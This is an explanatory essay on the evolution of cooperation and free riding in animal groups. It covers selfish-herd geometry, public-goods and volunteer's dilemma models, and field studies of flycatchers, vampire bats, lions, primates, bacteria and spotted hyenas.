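The heap is stable because a frog that stays out is more likely to die. Suppose nine frogs sit in a tight heap and the tenth sits on the opposite side of the pond. Half the rim is closer to the tenth frog than to the heap, so its risk is 50 percent. If it joined the heap and the frogs kept changing places, its risk would average 10 percent. The heap would be stable even if it increased the number of deaths. If it attracted a second snake, two frogs would die instead of one, but a lone frog would still be more likely to die than the average frog in the heap.

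Science 2.0's *WD Hamilton Selfish Herds and Other Biological Oddities* objects that such stories are fanciful and ignore the help that herd animals give each other, such as when cattle stand so that one animal's tail keeps insects off another. Hamilton admitted that the pond was a fantasy. He also knew that cattle may face outwards together against lions, but treated this as a separate matter because his models showed that herding could evolve without mutual defence. The objection does not affect that conclusion, but it is stronger against his further claim that similar behaviour is important in a wide variety of animals, which only field evidence can settle.

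On open ground, an animal's domain of danger is the area closer to it than to any other animal. At the edge of a herd, this area can be so large that a predator in its far parts would not notice the animal. *Geometry for mutualistic and selfish herds* (James, Krause and Bennett, 2004) therefore limits the domain to the range at which a predator can detect or attack prey. In the paper's simulations, animals that moved towards the neighbour they could reach soonest did better than those that followed Hamilton's rule of approaching the nearest one. These can be different neighbours because an animal may have to spend time turning round to reach the nearest.

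Competition for safe positions can distribute risk equally. In *Dynamics and risk sharing in groups of selfish individuals*, Monter, Heuthe and colleagues (2023) trained 100 simulated animals to keep their domains small without colliding. The animals formed a dense, rotating herd, and each moved repeatedly between the centre and the edge. Over time, their average domain sizes became almost identical. No animal could hold a safe position, because the size of its domain also depended on where its neighbours went.

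This equality may depend on the animals being identical. They learned from pooled experience and all followed the same rule, so no rare alternative competed with it. They also couldn't push each other aside, whereas a strong animal in a real herd might keep the centre for itself.

Risk is also unequal if the predator chases the slowest animal. *Gregarious Behaviour of Evasive Prey* describes a model in which fast animals gain by herding because the predator can then more easily pick out a slow one. Slow animals would be better off if the whole herd scattered, but they have to join it because one that stayed away on its own would reveal its weakness and become the preferred target.

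### When defence costs the defender

A musk ox that turns to face a predator may get hurt defending the herd, whereas a frog in a heap takes no risk for the others. The simplest model of such risky defence is the linear public-goods game, in which each of N animals can contribute one unit of fitness to a joint effort. The total is multiplied by a factor g and shared equally, so each contributed unit returns g/N to the animal that gave it. If g is below N, an animal loses fitness by contributing, whatever the others do.

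Suppose g is 3 and N is 10. If all ten animals contribute, each gives up 1 and receives 3, a net gain of 2. If one doesn't contribute, it gains 2.7, while the other nine net 1.7 each. If none contributes, all get 0, and a lone contributor would lose 0.7. Contributing nothing is therefore the only evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), although everyone would do better if everyone contributed. In a pair, a contributed unit returns 1.5 to its giver, so both animals contribute for their own benefit.

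The linear game may describe many real defences poorly, because each extra contributor in it adds the same amount. *The Limits of Our Explanation* discusses the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose cells hunt together by releasing digestive enzymes. Researchers often apply the linear game to it, but a game that requires a minimum number of contributors might fit better. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* (Gareta García, van de Waal and colleagues, 2026) notes that the value of joint action often follows an S-shaped curve. The first few contributors achieve little, the next few make a large difference and the rest add almost nothing.

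### When one defender is enough

One animal can sometimes protect the whole group, for instance by giving an alarm call that spoils a predator's ambush. Each animal would prefer another to take the risk of calling, but if nobody calls, they all suffer. This is called the volunteer's dilemma, and Archetti (2009) applied it to animals in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*.

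Let b be what each animal gains from a successful defence and c what a defender loses, with c smaller than b. If each of the others holds back with probability x, the chance that they all do so is x^(N−1). The average payoffs are:

- Defend: b − c
- Hold back: b(1 − x^(N−1))

The payoffs are equal when x^(N−1) = c/b. Each animal therefore defends with probability

1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

and the chance that nobody defends, x^N, is

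(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

As with Hawks and Doves, this mixture is stable because each behaviour does better when it is rarer. Archetti points out that the two games are equivalent when there are only two animals. The results for c/b = 0.2 are as follows.

| Group size | Chance that each animal defends | Chance that nobody defends | Average number of defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.60 |
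| 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1.64 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 1.62 |

The average number of defenders hardly changes as groups grow, but the number varies more. Three or four animals may defend when one would be enough, and at other times none do. The chance that none defend approaches 0.2 as group size increases.

Every animal averages b − c, or 0.8b, in a group of any size. A lone animal that always defended itself would get the same, so the animals gain nothing from having others to share the work. If ten animals took turns perfectly, each would average 0.98b, but they would need a way to coordinate. Archetti gives the example of Florida scrub jays, which take turns as sentinels with little overlap.

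The mixture for groups of ten is also possible if 16 percent of the population always defend and the rest never do. Permanent free riders and permanent defenders then coexist and do equally well. Archetti therefore sees the difficulty as how a group can make defence more reliable, rather than why free riders fail to take over.

According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments generally confirm this theory's prediction that each player volunteers less often in a larger group, but not its prediction that the whole group fails more often. *Guppies in large groups cooperate more frequently in an experimental test* contradicts the first prediction, as its title indicates.

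Defence might be safer in larger groups. Guppies in the largest groups spent the least time in refuges while a simulated predator was visible, although those in intermediate groups spent the most. If dilution cut the danger to a defender in a group of ten by 90 percent, c/b would fall from 0.2 to 0.02. Each animal would then defend with a probability of 0.35, and the chance that nobody defended would drop from 17 percent to about 1 percent.

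A more damaging predator has a similar effect, because it makes a successful defence more valuable. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) reports that successful defence is more likely when failure would do more harm. In a group of ten, doubling b would cut the chance that nobody defends from 17 to 8 percent.

### Several defenders, near neighbours and relatives

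Many predators and rival groups are too strong for a single defender. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* describes a version of the game in which defence succeeds only if enough animals take part, and defenders pay the cost even if it fails. An animal's help then matters only when the group is exactly one defender short. Defending pays if

b × (chance that the group is one short) > c

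In a group of ten that needs three defenders, with c/b still 0.2, a lone defender loses c and achieves nothing, so complete free riding is stable. But if each animal defends with a probability between 0.11 and 0.36, the others are one defender short often enough that the expected benefit of defending exceeds c. Above 0.36, there are usually enough defenders already. The group therefore has two stable outcomes. Defence disappears if the probability starts below 0.11, but if it starts higher, the probability settles near 0.36 and the defence succeeds 77 percent of the time.

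A small rise in the danger can end defence abruptly. With these numbers, the chance that the group is exactly one defender short never exceeds 31 percent, so if c/b is above 0.31, no animal can gain by defending and complete free riding is the only stable outcome. If all ten animals must take part, however, full participation is stable, because any animal that held back would ruin its own defence. Archetti found that defence was most likely to fail when it required an intermediate number of defenders. Peña et al. (2024) report that even when a group needs several volunteers, larger groups can still have a smaller proportion of volunteers and succeed less often.

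Defence is easier to explain if its benefits fall mainly on the defender and those nearby. Gareta García and colleagues give the example of meerkats, where the animals closest to a sentinel benefit most from its warnings. In the linear game with ten animals and g at 3, a defender that keeps 40 percent of what it produces gets back 1.2 for each unit it contributes. It therefore defends regardless of what the others do, and they benefit as a by-product.

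The volunteer's dilemma changes in the same way. Suppose a defender gets the full benefit, b, but an animal that holds back gets only 90 percent of it when another defends. In a group of ten, each animal defends with a probability of 0.22, and the chance that nobody does falls to 9 percent. Defending earns 0.8b after the cost, so a free rider that gets less than 80 percent of b does worse than a defender even when the defence always succeeds, and free riding disappears.

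Relatives give an animal another reason to defend. In the linear game, if r is the average relatedness to the rest of the group, Hamilton's rule favours contributing when

g/N + r × g(N − 1)/N > 1

When g is 3 and there are ten animals, the left-hand side is 1.65 for full siblings and 0.975 for half-siblings, so full siblings defend but half-siblings narrowly fail to.

For the volunteer's dilemma, Archetti derived the chance that an animal holds back as

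x = (c / (b[1 + r(N − 1)]))^(1/(N−1))

In a group of ten full siblings with c/b = 0.2, each animal defends with probability 0.31. The chance that nobody defends is 2.5 percent, compared with 17 percent if the animals are unrelated. A failure to defend matters more to each sibling because it also harms the other nine.

Even so, a large family may not defend itself reliably. If an attack harms every member equally, failure becomes less likely once the family exceeds a certain size. If the harm is divided among the members, as when a predator takes a single victim, each animal's share of the risk falls as the group grows, so it has less reason to defend. Archetti found that the chance of a successful defence is then usually highest at an intermediate group size. But outsiders still gain by joining a group of that size, so it keeps growing unless the residents keep them out.

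### When one animal has more to gain

Free riding also depends on how a group divides what it defends. Suppose the strongest of ten animals takes 60 percent of the food from a jointly defended territory, and the others share the rest equally. With g at 3, the strongest gets back 1.8 for each unit it contributes, a net gain of 0.8. A weaker animal would get back only 0.13 for each unit it contributed, so it does better to contribute nothing and still receive 0.13 from each unit the strongest contributes.

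The strongest animal can gain less than the free riders. If it takes 35 percent, it gets back 1.05 for each unit it contributes, a net gain of 0.05, while each of the others gains 0.22. Gavrilets and Fortunato found a similar result in models of conflict between groups. According to *The altruistic side of aggressive greed* (2014), a news release about their work, high-ranking animals fought harder and had a smaller net benefit than low-ranking ones, which contributed nothing. Total effort usually rose with inequality. The release calls the high-ranking animals' behaviour "seemingly altruistic", but it is not fully altruistic, because they still gain by defending.

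Inequality can also hinder cooperation. *The ecology of wealth inequality in animal societies* reports that differences in the resources individuals can invest typically reduce cooperation, whereas differences in social influence can promote it.

When one defender is enough to protect a group, the animal with most to gain need not be the one that defends it. *Evolutionary Stability in the Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma* (He, Wang and Li, 2014) models groups with one strong animal and several equally weak ones, where the strong animal either gains more from the defence or loses less by providing it. Two outcomes can be stable in this model. In one, the strong animal always defends and the weak never do. In the other, the strong animal never defends and each weak one does so with some probability, as in the ordinary volunteer's dilemma. The outcome a population reaches depends on how its members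 behaved at the start.

With nine weak animals, each with a c/b of 0.2, the second outcome leaves the group undefended 16 percent of the time. It is stable only if the strong animal's own c/b is above 0.16, because below that the strong animal does better to step in. Both outcomes are stable if its c/b is 0.18, but at 0.1 the only stable outcome is for it to do all the defending.

An earlier analysis by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann had suggested that all the animals would sometimes defend, the strong one least often. In the model by He and colleagues, this mixture is unstable, so small changes in behaviour push a population towards one of the other two outcomes. They compare these outcomes with social insects, since queens police egg-laying in some species and workers do so in others.

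An animal may also stay out of a fight because it is too far away. Gareta García and colleagues modelled groups that spread over several food patches when one patch could not feed them all. Animals further from a contested patch lose more by travelling to it, and each joins the fight only if it expects a net gain. The winners share the food equally with members that stayed away. Absent members therefore affect the others as free riders would, but they stay away partly because of distance. Gareta García and colleagues argue that theorists may have paid too much attention to cheating and too little to coordination in large groups.

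Cooperation within a group doesn't require its members to act for each other's benefit. The frogs form a heap because each tries to put others between itself and the snake, and a strong animal may defend a territory only for the food it will take there. In both cases, each animal stays in the arrangement because it benefits from doing so. A free rider in the volunteer's dilemma contributes nothing, and can persist only because other animals still gain by defending when it does not.

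If the strongest animal defends the group because it takes a larger share of the food, the weaker animals could lose by stopping its greed completely. In the linear game with ten animals, if the nine weaker ones joined together and forced an equal division of the food, the strongest would recover only 0.3 of each unit it contributed. It would then stop defending, and all ten would get nothing. The weaker animals would do better to reduce its share from 60 percent to just over a third, so that it still gains by defending.

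## Experiments: refusing to help and removing the strongest

In a model, an animal fails to help because the modeller gave it that rule, but a real animal may do so because it is ill, young or too far away. Any of these might also explain how its neighbours treat it afterwards. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing which animal will fail to help, or which powerful one to remove, and then recording what the others do.

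### Flycatchers whose neighbours did not come

Pied flycatchers are small migratory songbirds that readily nest in boxes close to one another. If an owl settles near a nest, the parents mob it, calling loudly and diving at it, and neighbouring pairs often join them. The noise can attract other predators. Krama (2007), in *Mobbing Behaviour in Birds*, describes a test in 56 areas of Latvian forest, each with two nestboxes that held a quail's egg. One box played a tape of mobbing calls and the other a blank tape. By the next morning, predators had raided 13 of the boxes with calls and only one of the silent ones. In a second test, 22 of the 23 boxes that martens raided had played calls for 15 minutes rather than two. Parents therefore gain a lot when neighbours help them drive an owl away quickly. How much the neighbours lose by helping is less certain, because the tests measured the danger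 to the nest where the birds were calling, not to a helper's own nest some way off.

Krama, Indrikis Krams and their colleagues then tested whether flycatchers help only those neighbours that have helped them. In 17 of 34 pairs of neighbouring nests, they caught both parents at one nest and put a stuffed tawny owl beside the other for 15 minutes. They also played the captives' alarm calls, so that the captives seemed to be at home but did not come to help. An hour later, they put the owl beside the nest of the birds they had released. Neighbours came to help in only four of the 17 cases. In the other 17, where the team caught no birds, all the parents helped their neighbours and later received help in return.

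Birds that had just been trapped might have mobbed so oddly that others kept away. The team therefore arranged nests in 32 groups of three, and again caught one pair while the owl was at a second pair's nest. The third pair was free to help and always did. An hour later, owls appeared at the other two nests at once, and the second pair joined the neighbours that had helped it. Since a pair can't mob in two places, this shows only a preference. In 16 further groups, the owl appeared only at the former captives' nest. The second pair still stayed away, but the third pair, which had never needed the captives' help, came, so odd mobbing by the captives was evidently not what kept the second pair away.

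Tit for tat would produce this pattern, but part of it has a simpler explanation. An owl 50 metres away also threatens the neighbours' young, so they may join the mob to protect their own nest, which would make their help a by-product benefit. They may also prefer to mob beside birds that have joined them before, because mobbing alone is more dangerous. That could explain the choice between two owls. It fits the single-owl test less well, because the former captives were already mobbing at their own nest, so a helper would have had company anyway.

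Krama, Vrublevska and colleagues (2012), in *You mob my owl, I'll mob yours*, found that distance affected whether pairs helped each other. Pairs nesting 20 to 24 metres apart always helped, whatever their neighbours had done before, while pairs 69 to 84 metres apart helped only if the neighbours had previously helped them. A nearby owl seems to be reason enough to mob. *The excuse principle can maintain cooperation through forgivable defection* reports that flycatchers also forgave neighbours they perceived as unable to help. In the earlier experiments, the captives were out of sight, so their neighbours had no sign that they were unable to help. Such forgiveness would prevent one missed turn from permanently ending cooperation.

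Leimar and McNamara still consider the matter unsettled. Mobbing often starts with parents whose nest is in danger, and birds that join later run less risk and are more likely to succeed. Joiners are often from other species, so reciprocity would require birds to keep track of a surprisingly wide range of partners.

Krama thinks they may do so. Early in the season, chaffinches that nested among year-round residents mobbed a stuffed owl vigorously, while those among newly arrived migrants responded weakly or not at all. A week later, the chaffinches among migrants mobbed much more. This suggests that familiarity matters, though a chaffinch might simply have learned which neighbours were likely to stay and join in.

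The flycatcher experiments are the clearest evidence that if an animal refuses to help others, it can be refused help later. But each experiment covered only a couple of encounters about an hour apart, and nobody counted how many young the refusers and helpers went on to raise.

### Help returned over months and years

Vampire bats feed only on blood, and a bat that has fed will often regurgitate some for a hungry companion. According to *Reciprocity*, a review of such exchanges in animals, early field observations found a correlation between help given and help received. Experimenters later tested this by removing a captive bat from its group, fasting it for a day and recording which bats fed it when it returned. Carter and Wilkinson did this with 20 bats over two years, and found that the food a bat had received from a partner predicted what it gave that partner much better than relatedness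 did. The researchers controlled which bat was hungry, but not which bats had helped each other before, so this finding is still a correlation.

In a later experiment, the researchers removed a female bat's main donor, usually her mother or daughter, so that the donor couldn't feed her. Females that had fed more unrelated females in earlier years coped better with the loss. Feeding several partners may therefore work as insurance, making a bat less dependent on any one partner's willingness to help.

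These relationships don't seem to depend on how the first meeting goes. *Long‐term cooperative relationships among vampire bats* describes how researchers put unfamiliar bats together in small cages and filmed them. An observer scored the first six hours for 35 pairs, counting bites and shoves as well as sniffing and licking. Neither the hostile nor the friendly behaviour strongly predicted which bats would later groom and feed each other. Living close together had more effect. *Forced proximity promotes the formation of enduring cooperative relationships in vampire bats* reports that bats forced to live together formed bonds that outlasted the confinement. A strategy that copies a partner's last act poorly describes animals that build up a relationship over weeks and don't abandon it after a bad start.

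The best evidence of exchange over years comes from observation. Superb starlings in Kenya live in groups of 7 to 60, and helpers feed breeding pairs' chicks and guard their nests. In *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025) analysed 40 breeding seasons over 20 years, with 563 helpers at 410 nests. Birds often switched between breeding and helping. Observers could have seen help returned in 528 pairs of birds, and they saw it in 142, after an average of 272 days.

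Helpers favoured relatives, but most of the help observed went to nests where the helper was unrelated to either parent. Allowing for kinship, birds helped 2.7 times as much at the nests of breeders that also helped them. The bias towards relatives was obvious after three seasons of data, but detecting the reciprocal pattern took at least 27, so most field studies would have missed it.

This doesn't establish that starlings help a bird because it has helped them. Earl and colleagues counted a pair as reciprocal if help went both ways at any time in the study, so the returned help could have come after the help it was supposed to explain. Two birds might help each other because each benefits from having the other in its group. Females that stayed in the group where they hatched never bred there and so could never receive help at a nest, yet 55 percent of their help went to non-relatives. They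 may benefit because adults survive better in larger groups.

Earl and colleagues suggest experiments with recorded calls, which have already worked with dwarf mongooses. When researchers played calls that made one mongoose seem to keep watch more often, its companions groomed it more later that day.

### Lionesses that hang back

Female lions defend a shared territory, and any of them can benefit from the defence without taking part. Heinsohn and Packer played the roars of unfamiliar females to eight prides, 6 to 15 times each over two years. *Modes of Cooperation During Territorial Defense by African Lions* (Grinnell 2002) explains that some lionesses consistently led the approach to the loudspeaker while others lagged behind. Leaders evidently remembered which companions were unreliable, because a leader approached more slowly and watched her companion more carefully when paired with a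 laggard than when paired with another leader.

The leaders nevertheless kept going. ProSocial World (2022) recounts that they did not punish the laggards, and that they were neither dominant nor more successful at raising offspring. If they had played tit for tat, they would have stayed behind next time, but then the pride might have lost its territory. Grinnell argues that a leader loses less by tolerating a laggard than she gains by defending the land. A companion is also valuable because lionesses in groups are much better than single mothers at protecting cubs from strange males.

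Male lions seem to pay even less attention to their companions' behavior. Grinnell and colleagues found that resident males approached the loudspeaker in all 28 trials in which they faced a similar number of simulated intruders. How quickly and how often they approached did not depend on whether their companions were relatives. A male coalition holds a pride for less than three years on average, so a male that lets intruders in may lose his only chance to breed.

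The recordings could show who arrived first, but not what each lioness contributed on other days. A laggard might hunt more or spend more time with the cubs. She might also suffer a small loss later, even if she wasn't punished during a playback.

### Whether animals that help less do better

Free riding threatens cooperation only if animals that help less leave more offspring as a result. *Cheating and punishment in cooperative animal societies* (Riehl and Frederickson, 2016) reviews the evidence on this from vertebrates that breed cooperatively and from social insects. It concludes that uncooperative animals usually have lower fitness than cooperative ones, and that both cheating and punishment are probably rarer than biologists often suppose. Where cheating does seem to raise fitness, the benefit usually shrinks as cheating becomes more common.

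Animals that help little may also differ from the others in condition, age or what they stand to gain. A thin animal may need to feed while the others keep watch, and a young one may be bad at fighting. Another may have no offspring in the nest the group is defending. All of them might have inherited the same rule, such as "help when you can do so without much harm to yourself", in which case there is no separate cheating strategy for selection to favour.

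These differences can also hide a benefit of helping less. Suppose a healthy helper raises four young and a sick animal that doesn't help raises two, but the sick one would have raised only one if it had helped. An observer who compared the two would conclude that not helping was harmful, although it had doubled the number of young the sick animal raised. The lower fitness of uncooperative animals is therefore good evidence that they are not thriving cheats, but weaker evidence that they would do better by helping more. To test whether they would, experimenters would have to change how much similar animals help and count their offspring.

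Some experiments have changed the amount of help without measuring the effect on fitness. House mice sometimes nurse their young together, and *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* reports that females whose partners were absent for 4 or 12 hours did not punish them or nurse for longer to compensate. In the cichlid *Neolamprologus pulcher*, subordinates help a dominant pair to breed. Naef and Taborsky (2020), in *Commodity-specific punishment for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish*, controlled two kinds of help separately and found that the response depended on which kind the subordinate had failed to give.

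The house mouse study suggests that punishment might appear in the fish and not in the mice because it is safer in a clear hierarchy, where a dominant animal has little reason to fear retaliation. If so, the animals best able to punish free riders can also most easily take from the weak, and they may use punishment to make subordinates work for them.

Free riders may also miss part of the benefit. *Determinants of hyena participation in risky collective action* found that spotted hyenas that joined forces against lions were more likely to feed at the disputed carcass afterwards than those that held back.

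### Taking away the males that stop fights

A powerful animal may also protect weaker ones. In some primates, high-ranking individuals break up fights between others without taking sides, which primatologists call policing. Jessica Flack and colleagues tested the effects of policing in a captive group of pigtailed macaques by temporarily removing powerful males that did much of it. *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems* describes a group of 84, including four adult males and 25 adult females, living in a large compound at a primate centre in Georgia, USA.

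In *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies* (2005), Flack and colleagues reported that when those males were absent, fights and aggression became more common, friendly behaviour became less common, and opponents reconciled less often. *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* (2006) reported that the monkeys also groomed, played and sat with fewer and less varied partners. So weaker animals may lose by driving out the strongest, even if it takes more than its share of food or matings.

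The experiment used a single group of monkeys. Removing a male also takes away a rival, a mate and a companion, not just his policing, and his absence may encourage others to test their rank. The monkeys lived in an enclosure, where the loser of a fight couldn't go far. Wild animals that could move away might need policing less.

*Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* considers whether policing fights benefits a powerful animal mainly by keeping the group stable, and sets out two more self-serving possibilities. A male might break up his rivals' fights to keep them from rising in rank, as fallow deer bucks appear to do. He might also protect females from each other so that they stay in the group and mate with him. In either case, peace among the weaker animals would be a by-product of his effort to keep his own advantages.

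Beisner and McCowan (2013), in *Policing in Nonhuman Primates*, also doubt that policing has to be impartial. They studied seven large captive groups of rhesus macaques and argued that an animal can help keep order by taking sides, for instance by supporting an unrelated subordinate. This support is called a bridging coalition when the helper outranks both fighters. They propose that such an intervention may reduce conflict in the whole group, whatever the helper gains from it.

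### A baboon troop after its most aggressive males died

In the early 1980s, a tourist lodge in Kenya's Masai Mara reserve enlarged its rubbish pit, and a troop of olive baboons came to live on the refuse. Some males from the neighbouring Forest Troop went there at dawn to compete for food. Sapolsky and Share (2004) report in *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* that meat in the pit carried bovine tuberculosis, and that all the Forest Troop males that fed there died between 1983 and 1986. They made up 46 percent of the troop's adult males, and no other member died.

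These males had been more aggressive than the rest, but their average rank was no higher, so the disease had not necessarily removed the strongest. By 1986 the troop was noticeably calmer. Sapolsky and Share paused detailed observation until 1993. By then every adult male had joined from elsewhere after the deaths, yet the troop was still calm. They compared its behaviour from 1993 to 1996 with its behaviour before the outbreak and with that of another troop about 50 kilometres away.

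Forest Troop still had a hierarchy. Males contested rank about as often as in the comparison troops, the overall rate of aggressive interactions was similar, and the top male still kept his position for about a year. However, in the comparison troops, about 80 percent of dominance encounters were between males more than two ranks apart, which usually meant that a high-ranking male was harassing or displacing one who posed no threat to him. In Forest Troop that proportion was significantly lower, and more of the encounters were between close rivals. Males also attacked females less, and the two sexes groomed each other more.

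Low-ranking males seem to have benefited. Before the outbreak they had raised levels of glucocorticoids, which are stress hormones, but low-ranking males in the later troop did not. Sapolsky and Share also darted males with an anxiety-inducing drug, which increased nervous behaviour in low-ranking males of the comparison troop but not in those of Forest Troop.

The weaker males had an easier life, but there is no good evidence that they fathered more young, so whether selection favoured the strong any less is unknown. Rank accounted for about 25 percent of the variation in reproductive success in the later troop and 54 percent in the comparison troops, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten males in the later sample, Sapolsky and Share could easily have missed a real difference. They also estimated reproductive success from observed matings, without testing paternity.

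The newcomers were aggressive when they arrived. The five whose arrival the observers could date attacked females and displaced them from feeding places as often as newcomers did elsewhere. But females in Forest Troop groomed newcomers much sooner than females elsewhere did. Sapolsky and Share found no sign that females rewarded good behaviour or withdrew from males that had just been aggressive. They think newcomers either copied the resident males or became calmer because the females were relaxed. Inherited differences can't explain why the calm lasted, since males joined from many surrounding troops.

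The deaths had also more than doubled the number of females per male, which might have reduced competition by itself. Sapolsky and Share checked five studies of other troops with at least two females per male, and those troops resembled the ordinary ones. The sex ratio is therefore an unlikely explanation, though five studies by different observers can't rule it out. *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source*, an essay published with the research, points out that a single study without experiments can hardly settle how the males acquired their behaviour.

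The macaques fought more without their powerful males, while the baboons became gentler without their most aggressive ones. These findings are compatible because power and aggressiveness are different traits, and a strong male can use his strength to stop fights. The macaques were also responding to a temporary absence, whereas the baboons had years to form new relationships.

Forest Troop shows that strong males can take less from the weak for at least a decade without weaker males having to combine against them, but not that this restraint is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Sapolsky and Share expected that a male who exploited the restraint could do well, and that the arrival of many males at once might destroy it. They also suggested that a Forest Troop male who moved elsewhere alone would be at a disadvantage if he stayed gentle, but that two who moved together might gain from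 each other's restraint. Clusters help tit for tat spread among defectors in a similar way, but nobody has tested this idea with baboons.

### Cheats that spread over generations

To see directly whether a cheat can invade, researchers need organisms that reproduce quickly, so they have used *Myxococcus xanthus*, the soil bacterium whose cells hunt together. When food runs out, tens of thousands of its cells gather into a mound. A small minority become spores that can survive starvation, while the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutants produce few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal cells.

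In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) mixed such cheats with normal cells and put them through repeated cycles of starvation and regrowth. The outcome depended on the strain. Some cheats persisted at high frequency with little effect on the population. Others spread until the population crashed, after which the cheats sometimes died out and the normal cells recovered. In some cases the whole population went extinct. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* notes that several laboratory experiments have found rapid increases in cheats, sometimes followed by crashes.

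An invented example shows how cheats can keep outcompeting the normal cells they depend on even as the population collapses. Suppose cheats begin as 1 percent of the cells, and in each cycle a cheat leaves twice as many spores as a normal cell. Cheats will make up 56 percent of the population after seven cycles and 91 percent after ten. If the total number of spores is proportional to the share of normal cells, the population will by then produce less than a tenth as many spores as it would without cheats.

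Even among bacteria, a cheat's success depends on which strains it meets. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* (Schaal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) tested one cheat against a variety of cooperative strains. The cheat could exploit only a very narrow range of them. It failed against every natural strain, because these harmed it in ways not specific to cheats. Its success against close relatives in a flask was therefore a poor guide to how it would do in the soil.

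The bacterial experiments measure invasion, unlike the work on birds, bats, lions and monkeys, but they concern free riding rather than taking by force. The mutants can't switch to helping when that would benefit them. A bacterial cell also can't remember which neighbour failed to help it, refuse to help that neighbour later, or join a familiar partner against a stronger rival.

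## Field records within groups: whether allies outweigh strength

An animal in a stable group can learn who is likely to help it and who is likely to help its rivals. If allies matter more than size or weapons, a small animal with many allies should beat a large one with few. Field workers have looked for this in spotted hyenas, bonobos, monkeys and chimpanzees by recording who won each contest, who joined in and, in a few cases, who left more offspring.

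Even if allies decide contests, selfishness may continue, because the animals with the most allies may be the ones that already eat first. They may use those allies to keep taking from the rest.

### Spotted hyenas: the help a rival could call on

Spotted hyenas live in clans that contain several families. Females stay in their clan for life, while most males leave within a few years of maturing. A male that joins a new clan starts at the bottom of its hierarchy, below all the females and the males that grew up there. Females usually dominate males, and they are slightly heavier on average, so they may dominate because they are stronger or fiercer.

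In *Social support drives female dominance in the spotted hyaena*, Vullioud, Davidian and colleagues (2018) tested a different explanation, that females dominate because they have more allies. They analysed 4,133 contests between 748 hyenas from eight clans in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater, recorded over 21 years, according to their institute's news release, *The power of social support* (Leibniz-IZW). For each contest, an algorithm predicted which of the two hyenas each clan member would support, based mainly on family ties and earlier observations of who helped whom. The hyena with more predicted supporters won almost every time. Sex and body mass made a negligible difference once the researchers accounted for support.

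The supporters did not have to do anything. A hyena apparently gives way when its opponent could call on more help, just as the weaker animal in the two-animal models gives way when it would probably lose.

This would explain why females dominate males, since native females live among their relatives and immigrant males have left theirs. It also predicts that females should dominate less in clans where many males have stayed at home, and in those clans males won almost as often as females.

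*Evaluating drivers of female dominance in the spotted hyena* (2022) used 30 years of observations of three clans in Kenya's Maasai Mara reserve and reached a different conclusion. It recorded whether another hyena actually joined an attack, instead of estimating who might. Males received more help than females, the opposite of what we would expect if help explained female dominance. The odds that an attacker received help were 3.6 times as high for immigrant males as for females, and 2.6 times as high for adult males still living in their native clan. Hyenas mostly joined attacks on females. Adult females readily made immigrant males submit without help, and were slightly less successful with it. Help may not have caused the lower success, because hyenas may join in mainly when the target resists.

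The sexes also behaved differently when no third hyena was involved. Adult males started unprovoked attacks at 55 to 64 percent of the female rate and showed unprompted submission 60 to 70 percent more often than females. Loss of allies can't be the whole reason, because native males, who still lived among their relatives, behaved the same way as immigrants.

One result from the Mara does support Vullioud and colleagues. Native males that attacked a female made her submit about as often as female attackers did, whereas the odds for immigrant males were only about an eighth as high. Native and immigrant males are about the same size, but only the natives have family nearby.

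The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If animals yield to opponents who could get help, allies will seldom need to join in, and records of actual help will make allies look unimportant. Vullioud and colleagues also included contests between members of different clans, which the Mara researchers left out, and the two populations may differ. Potential allies clearly influence who wins, but it is unsettled whether they fully explain female dominance or only add to a difference in aggressiveness.

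### How hyena alliances preserve inherited rank

Hyenas inherit their rank in the clan they are born into. A cub ranks directly below its mother and above its older siblings. Support from its mother and other allies helps it beat much larger animals. According to Scientific American, researchers have seen severely wounded hyenas become dominant over healthy ones.

Hamilton's rule explains why a mother would help her daughter to a higher rank. If helping means that the mother has a fifth of an offspring fewer and the daughter has one more, selection favours it, because their relatedness is a half, and half of one is more than a fifth. When many mothers do this, the families at the top stay there. Their allies protect their first claim on food, and a strong hyena from a low-ranking family has little chance against them.

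Alliances can occasionally overturn this order. *Social alliances improve rank and fitness in convention-based societies* (Strauss and Holekamp, 2019) used records from 27 years and five generations of hyenas, and found that those that repeatedly formed coalitions with their top allies were more likely to rise in rank. PBS's *For Hyenas, Climbing the Social Ladder is Easier with Friends* reports that the data covered 249 adult females and more than 12,500 aggressive interactions. Lower-ranking females successfully challenged higher-ranking ones in only a small fraction of these interactions. Far more often, a high-ranking female was reasserting her position.

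Waffles made the most dramatic rise. She began as the lowest-ranking female in her clan and was neither the largest nor the strongest, but with her allies she reached the top within about a year. Her case is exceptional. *Maladaptive evolution or how a beneficial mutation may get lost*, a modelling paper that discusses these findings, describes such a change as unlikely for a very low-ranking female, especially in a large clan.

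Strauss and Holekamp found that changes in rank could greatly affect a female's lifetime reproductive success, and that small differences in rank grew over the generations as daughters inherited them. This is rare evidence linking coalitions to lifetime fitness, but it is only a correlation, since a healthy and persistent female might be better at both keeping allies and raising cubs.

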